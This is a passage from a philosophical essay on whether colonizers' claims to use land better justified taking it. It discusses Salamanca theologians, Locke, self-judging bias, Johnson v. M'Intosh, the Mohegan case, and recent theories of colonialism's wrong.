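Vera Cruz argued that a right to tribute does not entitle a Spaniard to take the Indians' fields, because tribute is a share of what the people produce and does not include the land. A Spaniard who takes formerly cultivated land on his own authority is a thief, and must return it and pay for the damage. A grant from the viceroy or the emperor does not generally help him, because rulers have only the power their people gave them, and the Indians had never given away their fields.

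Vera Cruz then wrote that hills and empty places belong in common to the people whose boundaries enclose them, and that land inside those boundaries is theirs "even if it remains untilled". He accepted that God had at first given the earth to everyone and that the first occupant could take what he found, but he held that this no longer applied once peoples had occupied and divided the land. He compared this with a Spanish town, whose lord could not keep the common hunting ground or the fishing in the river for himself.

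Pufendorf made much the same argument more than a century later, and it would apply even to the sacred mountain if the mountain lay within the people's borders.

Vera Cruz had also noticed that the Indians moved their fields from year to year, so land that looked idle might be planted with maize the next year. Cattle wandered into the crops, people went hungry, and the herds' owners rarely paid for the damage. He did not think payment would be enough, since the Indians had no duty to guard their fields against other people's animals.

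Veracruz also distrusted the sales. Some Spaniards had bought land from an Indian governor for a jug of wine, a pair of boots or a horse, although the land belonged to the whole community. López Lomelí's *El derecho de propiedad en Alonso de Veracruz* discusses Veracruz's later question on purchases, in which he held that a buyer had to find the real owner, get free consent and pay a just price. A deed from the governor did not meet these requirements.

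López Lomelí concludes that, in Vera Cruz's view, the Indians' title did not depend on how they used their land. This is nearly right, but Vera Cruz made two exceptions.

Vera Cruz thought that a ruler could redistribute a surplus. Suppose a community has a thousand acres of pasture and needs six hundred, while the towns nearby are short of meat. Vera Cruz would let the viceroy grant some of the other four hundred acres to a rancher, even over the community's objection, because people who have more than they need owe something to those in need. Vattel later applied a similar principle of need to European colonists, but Vera Cruz attached conditions to it. The grant had to serve the common good, not just move a surplus from one owner to another, and it had to do as little harm as possible. It was void if empty land elsewhere would do, even at a distance.

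Vera Cruz also doubted that the Indians shared much in this common good. He asked what use plentiful cattle were to an Indian who kept none, or wheat to one who lived on maize. He granted, explicitly for the sake of argument only, that the Spaniards' presence might benefit the Indians by keeping them from falling away from the faith. In his later discussion of purchases he was more accommodating, and held that the Indians benefited partly because Spaniards with their own land to sow would not have to take the Indians' bread through violent exactions.

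The other exception, that land with no definite possessor was open to the first occupant, is more damaging. Vera Cruz applied it to the country of the Chichimecas, mobile peoples north of settled Mexico. He wrote that they had no towns with marked boundaries, wandered like beasts and did not till the soil, so Spanish cattle did them no injury by eating the grass. He gave no sign of having asked where they hunted or whether they defended one valley against another band. His rule protected untilled land well if a settled people lived next to it, but gave almost no protection to a people that lived entirely from untilled land.

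### The titles that could let conquest back in

Early in the second part of *De Indis*, Vitoria said he would reject seven grounds for Spanish rule and accept "seven or eight" others. Several of the grounds he accepted had nothing to do with the Indians' capacities. In the third part, he argued that Spaniards had a natural right to travel to the Indies and live there if they did no harm, to trade, and to share in things that the inhabitants left open to other foreigners, such as gold in common ground or pearls in the sea. He also argued that they had a right to preach. In his view, if the Indians obstructed these rights by force, and persuasion and self-defence had both failed, Spain could make war and might eventually take their cities. It could also intervene to protect innocent people from human sacrifice or tyranny.

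A conqueror could use this list to justify conquest by sending traders and a friar, waiting for somebody to attack them, and reporting that persuasion had failed. Vitoria saw part of this danger. He thought the Indians might reasonably fear armed strangers, and that Spaniards who fought off an attack made out of such fear should not treat the attackers as guilty enemies. But the people best placed to report what had happened would usually be Spanish.

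Vitoria was unsure how many titles to Spanish rule were valid because he would neither affirm nor altogether condemn one based on incapacity. Some people said that the Indians, though not quite witless, could not run a proper state, and that the king of Spain might govern them for their own good. Vitoria observed that if all the adults in a country died, a neighbouring prince could surely take charge of the children until they grew up. The comparison with children, which had protected the Indians' property, could thus be used to take away their government. Vitoria required such a prince to act for the Indians' benefit and not merely for Spanish profit, but Kant later denied that good results could justify this kind of force.

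A guardian's powers also end when the ward comes of age, and a court can hold the guardian to account before then. But it is hard to say when a people comes of age, and the king of Spain had no court above him.

Historians disagree about how to judge the school on this point. Hanke (1949) was sympathetic, as the title of his *La lucha por la justicia en la conquista de América* ("The struggle for justice in the conquest of America") suggests. Antony Anghie (2005), in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, reads Vitoria as a founder of colonial law. He argues that recognizing that the Indians had reason exposed them to conquest. In his view, it made them subject to a supposedly universal law that closely matched what Spaniards wanted to do in America, and they became lawbreakers when they resisted it.

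The rights to travel and trade were one-sided in practice, because Indians were in no position to send fleets to trade in Seville. The Spanish Crown also shut foreign merchants out of its American ports, so it did not extend these rights to French or English traders.

Others reply that the doctrine gave the Crown less than it wanted. In November 1539 Charles V wrote to the head of Vitoria's convent, ordering the friars to stop discussing his title to the Indies and to hand over what they had written. The order suggests that he did not see them as defenders of his claim. Andrew Fitzmaurice's *Sovereignty, Property and Empire* (2014) shows that European writers used the law of occupation against empire as well as for it, and counts the Salamanca theologians among the critics. Vitoria also remarked that the Portuguese traded profitably with similar peoples without conquering them.

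These replies are good evidence of what Vitoria intended and how the emperor took it. They answer Anghie less well, because he objects to what the doctrine permits. Vitoria could reject most of the reasons Spaniards gave for conquering Mexico and Peru and still leave a later conqueror with better ones.

### From inferior owners to inferior use

None of those lawful titles depends on who farms better, so the Salamanca theologians' answer to the better-use argument has to come from what they said about ownership. Suppose a boy of six inherits a hundred acres. He can't farm them, and his neighbour would get ten times as much from them as the boy's family ever did. On Vitoria's account, the neighbour may not take the land. Even if he becomes the boy's guardian and raises the yield tenfold, he doesn't own it and must account to the boy for the crop. Ownership therefore survives inferior capacity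 and, in this case, inferior use as well.

A defender of the better-user principle could object that the six-year-old boy doesn't choose his inability, while a people that could plough its valley but prefers to hunt there chooses the lower yield and might deserve less indulgence. Vera Cruz's treatment of surplus is the better reply, because the claim he recognized against owners came from need, not skill.

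But the boy's case assumes that his family already owned the farm. Vitoria's argument establishes who can own land but leaves open which land they have acquired. John Cotton could have agreed that the Indians of Massachusetts were as rational as anyone in Boston and owned their cornfields, and still have called the woods vacant. Answering him requires something like Vera Cruz's rule that a people owns everything within its bounds, and a less careless way of finding those bounds than Vera Cruz used for the Chichimecas.

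## The objection that colonizers judged their own case

Vera Cruz decided for himself that the Chichimecas had no boundaries. English settlers likewise decided for themselves that woodland was waste, and they expected to acquire that woodland.

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* holds that nobody may be judge in their own case. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) identifies the Roman emperor Justinian's law code as its classic statement and Bonham's Case (1610) as its leading English precedent. In that case, Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that a college of physicians, which could fine or imprison unlicensed doctors, was acting as both judge and party.

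Locke accepted the maxim that no one should judge their own case. In section 13 of the *Second Treatise*, he granted the objection that people without a government would have to do so, and that self-love would make them partial to themselves and their friends. He offered civil government as the remedy, but ruled out absolute monarchy because an absolute king also judges his own disputes. Sections 124 to 126 list what people lack without government: a settled and known law, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and the power to carry out a just sentence.

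Settlers and Indians lacked all of these in their dealings with each other. In section 14 Locke used a Swiss and an Indian bargaining in the woods of America as an example of two people in the state of nature, with no common government over them. By his own account, then, there was no impartial judge to decide whether a particular wood was waste. Yet in his chapter on property he lets the settler decide and start clearing.

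Locke saw no difficulty because he thought anyone could see how much land a man had taken for himself. He wrote in section 51 that there was no room for controversy about title when people took only what they could work and use. This is true of the settler's ten fenced acres but much less true of the woods outside the fence. Cotton and Williams had looked at the same woods and disagreed about whether anyone used them.

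The objection that colonizers judged their own case may concern reliability, because interested judges make mistakes. It may instead concern equality, because one equal has no authority to decide for another, even correctly. It may also concern abuse, because a rule that lets claimants judge their own cases will attract dishonest claims. These objections have different implications when a settler's judgement happens to be right.

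### How much interest distorts judgement

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair, chosen at random, played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before bargaining, each student guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same papers, and earned a reward for a close guess. The pairs had half an hour to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

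In the 26 pairs that only read the case and bargained, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, and nine pairs never settled. The students in each pair had no history with each other, had the same information, gained by guessing accurately, and differed only in which side they were on.

The students in the other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was smaller, at $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier experiments, warning people about the bias had not worked. People who heard about it expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

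Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to how people weigh evidence once they have a side. They also found it outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Interest also affects which standard of fairness people choose. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, who told people that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work and asked what a person who had worked ten hours should get. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, which is almost exactly the same hourly rate. People who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker said $30.29, about halfway between equal hourly rates and equal pay. Both answers are defensible, so a bias of this kind can be hard to catch. (A settler who measures land by bushels of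 wheat per acre is also choosing a defensible standard that suits him.)

Shared history can make people more biased when they judge their own case. Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019) found that when earlier dealings had left one bargainer richer than the other, people formed self-serving beliefs about how to settle the next dispute fairly.

In their list of reasons for emigrating, the Massachusetts settlers raised the objection that other people had long possessed the land, but they immediately answered it. The students in the experiment had to list the weaknesses in their case and were not asked to rebut them, which may be a better exercise.

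Inferring much about seventeenth-century Massachusetts from business students in mock lawsuits is risky. The settlers had far more at stake, which probably made them more biased, but they also had years to look at the land. A biased judge can still be right. In the researchers' earlier experiments, plaintiffs' predictions were nearly twice as high as defendants'. If Locke's ten-to-one ratio was inflated by the same factor, the true ratio was about five to one, and the English farmer still got more from an acre. Bias may matter more when the question is whether anybody uses a wood at all, because a man who wants the wood can overlook a few signs of burning and conclude that nobody uses it.

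The reliability objection therefore casts doubt on colonists' claims about the land, but better evidence can remove that doubt. If a neutral surveyor confirms a settler's report that a valley was empty, it no longer matters that the settler hoped to find it so.

### Why a correct decision might still wrong an equal

In a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) that Vermeule quotes, Thomas Hobbes made two separate objections to judging one's own case, one about reliability and one about equality. He argued that no man is fit to arbitrate his own cause, because everyone is presumed to act for his own benefit. He added that even if a man were perfectly fit, fairness would require admitting the other party as a judge too.

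Suppose a settler is never wrong about land. If he may decide who owns the valley, so may the Indian who hunts there, and they will probably disagree. If only the settler may decide, he has an authority over the hunter that the hunter doesn't have over him, and being right about land doesn't explain where he got it.

Pufendorf raised a similar difficulty about how people come to own things. A man who takes something from the common stock and calls it his is telling everyone else to keep off it, and Pufendorf could not see how a mere bodily act such as seizure could reduce other people's rights unless they consented. Immanuel Kant later argued that whoever declares a thing his own puts everyone else under an obligation they would not otherwise have had, and that one person's will cannot make law for all the others.

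Locke replied in section 28 that waiting for everyone's consent would be absurd: "If such a consent as that was necessary, Man had starved."

The reply works against someone who thinks people need permission to eat, but Locke's main rivals didn't think that. Grotius held that before property existed, people could take what they needed from the common stock, and nobody could justly take it from them. Under this right of use, they could eat without becoming owners. Pufendorf described a possible arrangement in which acorns belonged to whoever gathered them and the oak to nobody in particular. Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century English critic of Locke, concluded that a man could eat his acorns under the common right while he waited for mankind to agree about ownership.

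Locke has a deeper answer, which depends on counting almost any taking as labour, even picking up an acorn or drawing water from a spring. In his view, a man owns his labour before he touches the acorn, and other people already have a duty not to take what is his. When he gathers the acorn, that duty extends to it, so he hasn't imposed a new law on anyone. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen defends appropriation similarly, arguing that an appropriator changes the facts to which people's existing duties apply. Someone who stands still on a pavement, for example, makes others walk around him without imposing a new law on them.

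The pavement comparison suits an acorn better than a farm. Someone who fences ten acres requires other people to stay out for as long as he and his heirs keep the land fenced, and the people who used to hunt there bear most of the burden. Locke's argument from hunger can't justify this by itself, because a hungry man needs food but doesn't necessarily need a permanent right to exclude others from the land where it grew.

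Hunger is an even weaker excuse for a settler with neighbours. Locke's argument assumes that nobody could consult all of mankind, but a settler in Massachusetts could consult the village across the river. Colonists did so when they bought land, and if they could negotiate a price, they could also have accepted a refusal.

The equality objection also applies to the Indians, since an Indian who says that the woods belong to his people is judging his own case too. If neither side may decide for the other, somebody still has to use the woods in the meantime, and any rule about who that is will favour one side. Vitoria's presumption in favour of whoever is in peaceable possession is a sensible rule when a dispute has no judge, and in America it favoured the Indians. But it would equally favour the first families on the island with 900 idle plots, who could refuse every newcomer and never agree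 to a hearing.

### A case heard by the conqueror's court

A court can also belong to one side of the dispute it decides. In 1773 and 1775, chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations sold land north-west of the Ohio River to private buyers. William M'Intosh later received a land grant from the United States, and people claiming under the earlier sales sued him. No Indian nation was a party to the case. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, M'Intosh's side used Locke's labour theory to argue that the Indians had no ownership they could transfer.

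In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), Marshall ruled for M'Intosh on other grounds. He held that discovery had given the discovering European government, and later the United States, the exclusive right to acquire the land from its inhabitants by purchase or conquest. The Indians remained rightful occupants, but they could not sell full title to anyone else. Marshall explained that his court would not question this rule because "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny."

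The agreed facts favoured the Indians, so bias about the facts cannot be the main complaint here. Marshall accepted that the tribes had been in rightful possession of the land they sold. He called the claim to turn the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest "extravagant", and remarked that European rulers had "found no difficulty in convincing themselves" that Christianity and civilization amply compensated the Indians. But he concluded that no American court could question the claim, because most people's property in the country originated in it.

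He declined to defend the European principles, but he suggested that there might be some excuse for them in the character of the Indians, whom he called fierce savages living chiefly from the forest. He wrote that leaving them in possession meant leaving the country a wilderness. He was therefore using the better-use argument as an excuse after refusing to rule on it as a principle.

The rule of necessity might justify an American court in hearing the case, but it gives the Piankeshaw no reason to accept the American legal system's authority over their land. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains that American judges may hear a case in which they have an interest if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and nobody could otherwise hear it. Any American court would have had similar reasons to protect American land titles. But the rule only determines which judge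 may sit within a legal system. Under the ruling, the government whose courts decided the case was also the only buyer to whom the Piankeshaw could sell full title.

### A rule that invites abuse

The objection from abuse concerns the rule colonists relied on, whatever the merits of a particular claim. Rule-consequentialists hold that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. They would ask what happens when everyone knows that anyone may take land once he decides he would use it better.

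Suppose a hundred settlers invoke this rule. Thirty are right, and each of their takings raises the value of what the land yields by ten units, after subtracting what the holders lose. The other seventy are mistaken or lying, and each of their takings destroys six units. The thirty good takings add 300 units and the seventy bad ones destroy 420, so the total is 120 units lower than if nobody had taken anything. A ban is better than this rule even though it also stops the thirty good takings.

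Under the rule, a family that might lose its land next spring would also have less reason to clear stones or plant an orchard, even if no settler ever came. The rule would reward people for making land look badly used, since a rancher could let his herd ruin a field for two summers and then report that nobody was farming it properly.

These results depend on the numbers. If ninety of the hundred claims were sound, the self-judging rule would produce a much better total than the ban. If the settlers had to go to a competent court that stopped sixty of the seventy bad takings and allowed all the good ones, the society would gain 240 units, less the cost of the court. The argument from abuse therefore works against self-judged taking but could justify taking reviewed by a court. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it could justify a rule even if the same people lost every time.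 A rule-consequentialist who cares about who loses would have to give their losses extra weight.

A familiar complaint is that this reasoning looks like rule worship when a settler knows his own taking is one of the thirty good ones and holds back because of other people's bad takings. The usual reply is that the settlers who made the seventy bad takings are often just as confident, which the accident experiment makes easier to believe.

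### Whether anyone can avoid judging their own case

Vermeule thinks the maxim is a half-truth. American legislators set their own salaries, and American judges have ruled on laws about judges' pay. Some violations are unavoidable. If an appeals court may not decide the limits of its own power, a lower court or a legislature will end up deciding the limits of its own. Even where an impartial judge is available, appointing one may mean giving up expertise, independence or speed. He argues that anyone who objects that an arrangement makes someone judge in their own case must also ask whether this could have been avoided, and whether avoiding it would have been better overall.

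A defender of the colonists could fairly point out that there was no neutral power to judge between Massachusetts and its neighbours, and that someone had to decide whether a given wood was open to settlement. If the sachems had decided, they too would have been judging their own case.

But the comparison Vermeule asks for doesn't favor the colonists. When the delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 let members of Congress set their own pay, many delegates expected voters to punish greed, and one worried that the members would pay themselves too little. The Indians whose woods the Massachusetts General Court gave away could not vote its members out. Expertise doesn't justify the colonists' judging their own case either, because the people who burned and hunted the woods knew more about how the land was used than a court in Boston did. Vermeule shows that self-judging is sometimes tolerable, but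 mostly where there are other checks that the colonies lacked.

### What an impartial tribunal would cure

The British Empire did try something closer to an outside judge. The Mohegans of southeastern Connecticut claimed about 20,000 acres that they said the colony had reserved for them in the late seventeenth century. The colony's legislature then enlarged the town of New London to include their planting grounds. In 1703 their sachem Oweneco complained to the Crown with the help of Nicholas Hallam, a colonist who had his own dispute with Connecticut's courts. Queen Anne appointed commissioners, who met in 1705 under Joseph Dudley, the governor of Massachusetts, and ruled for the Mohegans. Connecticut denied that the commissioners had any authority over it and kept the land.

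Two more royal commissions followed. The last, in 1743, found for the colony, and in 1773 the Privy Council, the king's council in London, dismissed the Mohegans' appeal. They had waited seventy years for a final answer, and the one decision in their favour had never been enforced. (The power to carry out a just sentence was the last item on Locke's list.)

The commissions did not test the better-use argument directly. Marshall later described the controversy as a dispute over what the Mohegans had granted to the colony and what their deeds and treaties had reserved. The argument came up outside the hearings, in a 1725 essay by John Bulkley that used Locke to deny that Indians owned land they had not cultivated. Bulkley was the minister of Colchester, a town partly on land the Mohegans claimed, so his parishioners had a large stake in that conclusion.

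An impartial tribunal would answer the reliability objection to Bulkley's kind of argument if it gathered its own evidence and heard both peoples. Royal commissioners were an imperfect version of such a tribunal. They had less to gain from New London's fields than the Connecticut legislature did, but they were colonial officials serving a Crown that claimed ultimate title to Indian land. Dudley was also hostile to Connecticut's charter, and some of the colonists who helped the Mohegans hoped to profit from the land.

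A tribunal would also answer most of the objection from abuse, provided that nobody could take land before it ruled and that claimants could not choose its members. Connecticut's conduct after 1705 shows why the first condition matters, since a colony that keeps the land during an appeal has a strong incentive to keep appealing.

Impartiality alone would not meet the equality objection. Even if England had sent perfectly fair judges, it would still have been deciding for an equal if that people had never agreed to answer to them. The Mohegans, however, had asked the Crown to hear them, so Connecticut was the party that could complain of an imposed judge. Daniel Horsmanden of New York, one of the commissioners in 1743, argued that the Mohegans were a distinct people and that English law could not settle their dispute with English subjects. He said the dispute required "a law equal to both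 parties", and he took this to be the law of nature and nations. To meet his standard, a judge would need both peoples' consent to the hearing and a rule that each could accept without knowing which of them would be judged the better farmer.

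## The view that colonialism was wrong as domination and denial of recognition

Several recent philosophers apply a standard of equality like Horsmanden's to colonial rule as a whole. In their view, the central wrong was how colonizers treated people, and it would have remained even if colonial farms had fed everyone better. *On Relational Injustice*, for example, argues that colonialism was wrong whether or not it brought its subjects more benefits than harms.

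Some of these philosophers object to domination, which means being subject to other people's power without effective control over how they use it. Others object that colonizers denied people recognition, meaning that they did not treat colonized people's judgement and way of life as counting equally with anyone else's.

Both objections are easier to understand when they concern government than when they concern land. A people can lose its government and keep its fields, as many villagers in British India did, or lose most of its fields and still govern itself on the rest. So an argument against ruling a people does not automatically condemn taking their land.

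### Ypi on equal terms of association

Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), tries to explain why colonialism was wrong without assuming that colonized peoples had any right to their territory. She avoids this assumption because theories of territorial rights have often helped colonizers. If using land gives a right to it, Vattel could argue that hunters used it too lightly. If governing justly gives the right, a colonizer who promises juster government can claim the country. Ypi thinks ignorance of how Indigenous people lived explains only part of what early modern writers got wrong, so more accurate reports about them wouldn't have removed the difficulty.

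Ypi starts instead from Kant, who held that anyone may visit a foreign country and propose trade or closer relations, and that the inhabitants should not treat a visitor as an enemy for asking. When the claims of two peoples conflict, she thinks they have a duty to form a political association that can settle them. They have to agree on its rules as equals, and the rules have to keep giving both sides an equal say. Colonizers failed the first requirement by imposing their rule, and most also failed the second.

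Even a signed treaty may not meet the first requirement. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), the Maori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria. In the Maori text, they gave up something closer to administration and kept the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship", so it is hard to say what they had consented to.

Ypi argues that an imposed association is still wrong even if it has good results. She compares it to a forced marriage in which parents regret pushing their daughter into marrying a drunken tyrant, and make her marry a richer and more attractive man instead. The second husband is better, but she still had no say in whom she married.

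Better farming therefore gives a colonizer no authority over anyone. Need can justify a limited claim to land, though. If residents keep refusing fair offers, Ypi would let unarmed and desperate visitors use land that the residents can spare without losing their other rights, such as the right to life. A starving castaway might qualify, but an armed chartered company would not, even if it farmed the land better. The visitors' claim would be provisional, and they could not found colonial institutions on it.

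On this approach, Ypi can't say that colonizers took land that belonged to somebody else. Until two peoples have a fair association, she treats the territorial claims of both like preferences. If your friend likes red clothes, you have a reason to buy her a red present, even though red is no better than blue. Similarly, a former colonizer may have good reason to give back a sacred place to make amends to people it mistreated, but not because the place was theirs.

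Cara Nine thinks this leaves established ways of using land with too little protection. Weltman (2020) illustrates her objection in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*. Val and Adrien have agreed to build a movie theater on a plot of land. When a newcomer arrives, Ypi's principles entitle him to equal treatment. If the agreement is only a preference, he can reopen the question of how to use the plot, and Val and Adrien may have to abandon the theater.

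The same could happen to a people who have agreed to keep a valley for winter hunting. A thousand settlers arrive peacefully, join a shared assembly on equal terms, and propose growing wheat because it would feed more people. Ypi leaves the voting rules open, so the hunters might have a veto or might lose the vote. Either way, they would have to defend the hunt as one proposal among others, and the settlers could count wheat's higher yields in its favour. Nine would give independent moral weight to existing relationships and their obligations, so what the hunters owed one another in the valley would count against the settlers' plan whether or not the hunters owned the valley.

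Weltman replies that this remedy protects some political communities that colonizers created. Spain colonized Guatemala, and a political community grew out of that conquest. If its relationships now make it wrong for Germany to colonize Guatemala, Nine seems to be saying that the injustice of the first colonization has somehow been resolved. If she protects only just communities, many former colonies lose their protection, because nobody has righted the original injustice.

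This dilemma seems overstated. Even if their state began in a crime, Guatemalans can have obligations to each other that a German settler should respect, and respecting them doesn't settle what the state still owes to Maya communities. But Weltman is right that such obligations could sometimes be overridden. He prefers a view he finds in the political theorist Charles Beitz, that colonialism is wrong when it is unjust, and in rare cases it might not be unjust. Weltman imagines a starving man surrounded by people who use their land to grow peonies, and thinks it is permissible for the man to settle there and plant potatoes.

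This view gives more weight to better use than Ypi's or Nine's does, since potatoes, unlike peonies, feed people. But the starving man's claim comes from his hunger. Weltman would object just as much to landowners who let him starve while they sold surplus potatoes to buy luxuries, even if they were much better farmers than he is.

### Valentini's challenge

Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), doubts that colonialism involves any special wrong of the kind Ypi describes. She imagines Sweden taking over Canada without asking, but without violence. It then governs reasonably justly, protects everyone's liberties and gives Canadians equal votes. Most people feel that something is still wrong, and Valentini asks whom Sweden has wronged.

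The Canadians' lack of consent isn't enough to show that Sweden has wronged them as individuals. Most Swedes never consented to the Swedish government either, and a police officer who stops an assault doesn't need the attacker's consent. Requiring only that people endorse their membership in the state wouldn't help, because a few anarchists in Stockholm would then make Sweden's rule over its own citizens colonial.

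The other answer is that Sweden has wronged Canada as a group with a will of its own. Valentini objects that groups matter only because of what they do for individual people, so a tyranny's refusal shouldn't count if its subjects would welcome a takeover that improved their lives. One could protect only reasonably just groups, which would include Canada. But Valentini thinks many colonized societies, like their colonizers, probably were not reasonably just. Many, perhaps all, of the real cases would then lack the special wrong. She concludes that colonialism was terrible because of its murders, exploitation, racism and denial of equal status, all of which also occur outside colonialism.

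Her argument doesn't help a colonizer who claims to farm better. It might excuse only takeovers that make people's relations more just, and a larger harvest doesn't do that by itself. If an unjust society has no claim against a takeover as such, then neither Spain nor Mexico had one in 1550, and a milder French government could justifiably have annexed both. Valentini could accept this, since she applies the same test to everyone.

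### Self-determination in Stilz and Renzo

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, offers a reply to the problem of the anarchists. She asks why colonies had to become independent and begins with two simpler explanations. The first is that colonial governments violated human rights. They certainly did in King Leopold's Congo, where up to half the inhabitants died, but this explanation doesn't apply to a reformed colonial government that protects its subjects' rights.

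The second explanation is that colonial subjects had no vote, but annexation can seem wrong even when they have one. Stilz imagines that France, instead of helping Libya's rebels in 2011, had overthrown Qaddafi, annexed the country, governed it justly and given Libyans the same votes as the French. A referendum wouldn't make the union acceptable, because roughly six million Libyans would be voting alongside ten times as many French people. In similar real cases, Ireland elected members of the British parliament for over a century and France extended the vote to all adults in Algeria in the 1950s, yet most people think both countries were right to leave.

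Stilz's own explanation is that people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. Together they sustain a state by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with officials, and they have an interest in being able to see the result as their own. A legitimate government must protect basic rights, including subsistence and free political opinion, and most of its people must actually support their shared political life. Sweden's rule over a few dissenting anarchists isn't colonial, because Stilz doesn't require everyone's support and thinks that everyone has a duty to uphold some minimally just state.

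A bigger harvest gives people more to consume, but it can't make up for losing their role in shaping their own institutions. Output matters up to a point, since a people whose institutions could not keep its members fed would have a weaker claim to self-determination. Above that point, even raising the yield tenfold gives a colonizer no better claim to govern.

Stilz also thinks an imposed government can become legitimate. Her example is Hawaii, where American planters overthrew the monarchy in 1893 and more than nine in ten voters later supported statehood. But Native Hawaiians were a minority by then, so the vote had much the same defect as the referendum in France and Libya. Settler colonies in general have this problem, because a colonizer who takes enough land and settles enough of his own people on it will eventually win the vote.

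Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, tries to distinguish colonialism from annexation, which he thinks Ypi's account cannot do. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it imposed a political association on people against their will, but nobody he read called this colonialism. Renzo compares annexation to putting a man in a permanent coma, and colonialism to hypnotizing him. An annexed people stops acting as a people, while a colonized people still acts through its institutions, but the colonizer at least partly determines what it decides.

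The colonizer also has legal authority to do this, unlike a foreign power that bribes ministers or rigs elections. Under the law imposed on it, a colony therefore has no right to complain of the interference, and it loses powers such as making treaties. Marshall's rule that the Piankeshaw could not sell full title to private buyers took away one such power. Renzo thinks the wrong exists even under indirect rule, where local leaders keep some real influence. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders and hoped they would bring Africans into government, but Britain would still have controlled the outcome even if this had worked perfectly.

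Whether colonizers would use the land better is irrelevant to Renzo's argument, because a hypnotist who makes a man plough straighter furrows has still taken over his mind. But Renzo's comparison with hypnosis doesn't cover the common case of people giving up land under threat. Renzo holds that a man who opens a safe because a gunman threatens his children makes his own decision under duress, whereas a hypnotized man does not. By the same reasoning, a people that signs away a valley because an army is waiting suffers a serious wrong, but not the one Renzo thinks is distinctive of colonialism. He acknowledges this gap in a footnote, where he calls the taking of territory a further wrong of settler colonialism.

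### Treating people as incapable

Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo all concentrate too much on government. In their view, the fundamental wrong was that colonizers regarded the colonized as unable to manage their own affairs, like children or mentally incompetent adults. They call this the nonautonomy assumption. It encouraged colonizers to deny people self-government and made severe economic injustice and humiliation easier. Since such injustice and humiliation can continue after independence, they think their account also makes sense of neocolonialism.

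The account covers land better than Renzo's does, because seizing a people's fields is an economic injustice. It also helps explain why colonists readily believed better-use arguments. A colonist who already thought of Indians as children would see a low yield as proof that they couldn't look after a farm, and might think he was helping them by taking it. Vitoria had answered this by pointing out that a child still owns what his guardian manages.

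It is less clear that the nonautonomy assumption explains what is wrong with the better-user principle. A settler could regard the Indians as shrewd, competent adults and still claim their land because he would grow more on it. He would not have done them the injustice that Agrawal and Buchanan consider most basic. And if the assumption was objectionable only because it was false, the case for colonialism would have failed on its facts.

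Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that Agrawal and Buchanan have changed the subject. Ypi, Stilz and Renzo were looking for something wrong with every possible colony, even the kindest. A fundamental wrong is one that gives rise to the other serious wrongs or violates a more basic moral principle. Contempt could lie behind most of the cruelty in real colonies and still be absent from an imaginary one, so an account of contempt is compatible with an account of what is wrong in every case.

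He also gives three cases in which he thinks the assumption was missing, at least at first. James I's charter for Virginia called the inhabitants infidels and savages, but it let the colonists issue coins for trading with them, so James expected them to bargain rationally. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that its ruler had struck the French consul, which would not have been much of an insult if the French had seen the ruler as a child. Japan colonized Korea largely for strategic reasons, and Japanese settlers there clashed with colonial officials because the officials treated Koreans as potential citizens.

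The Algerian case is the most persuasive of the three. The Virginian case is weak because people can think someone fit to trade but unfit to govern. Sepúlveda accepted that the Indians had commerce but still wanted Spaniards to rule them. Calling Koreans "potential" citizens suggests that Japanese officials didn't think them ready yet. Still, the cases make it doubtful that contempt for people's abilities came first everywhere. Sometimes colonizers wanted the land or the harbours and later found reasons to look down on the inhabitants.

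### Recognition on the colonizer's terms

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, argues in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) that state recognition of Indigenous peoples can keep colonial power in place. He has in mind the land-claim settlements, self-government agreements and constitutional rights that Canada has offered since the 1970s. His argument challenges the view that if colonizers wronged people by failing to respect them, the obvious remedy is to start respecting them.

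Coulthard's argument draws on Frantz Fanon's criticism of Hegel. In Hegel's story, a master wants recognition from his slave, which makes him dependent on the slave and opens the way to mutual recognition. Fanon replied that a colonial master wants work from the slave, so he never has to treat the slave as an equal. Coulthard adds that a settler state mainly wants land. It can celebrate Indigenous languages and ceremonies while its own courts and ministries decide which claims to accept. Indigenous people who need the state's approval may then come to see themselves in its terms.

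Canadian law shows that recognizing Indigenous ownership may change little. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), Canada's Supreme Court recognized Aboriginal title as a right to the land itself, but held that governments could infringe it for purposes such as farming, mining and general economic development, provided they dealt fairly with the holders, which would ordinarily include compensation. Governments could therefore still use better-use arguments to override Indigenous ownership, though no longer to deny it. On Coulthard's view, accurate figures for the gains from a mine wouldn't remove the objection, because the state would still be deciding whether those gains were worth the loss.

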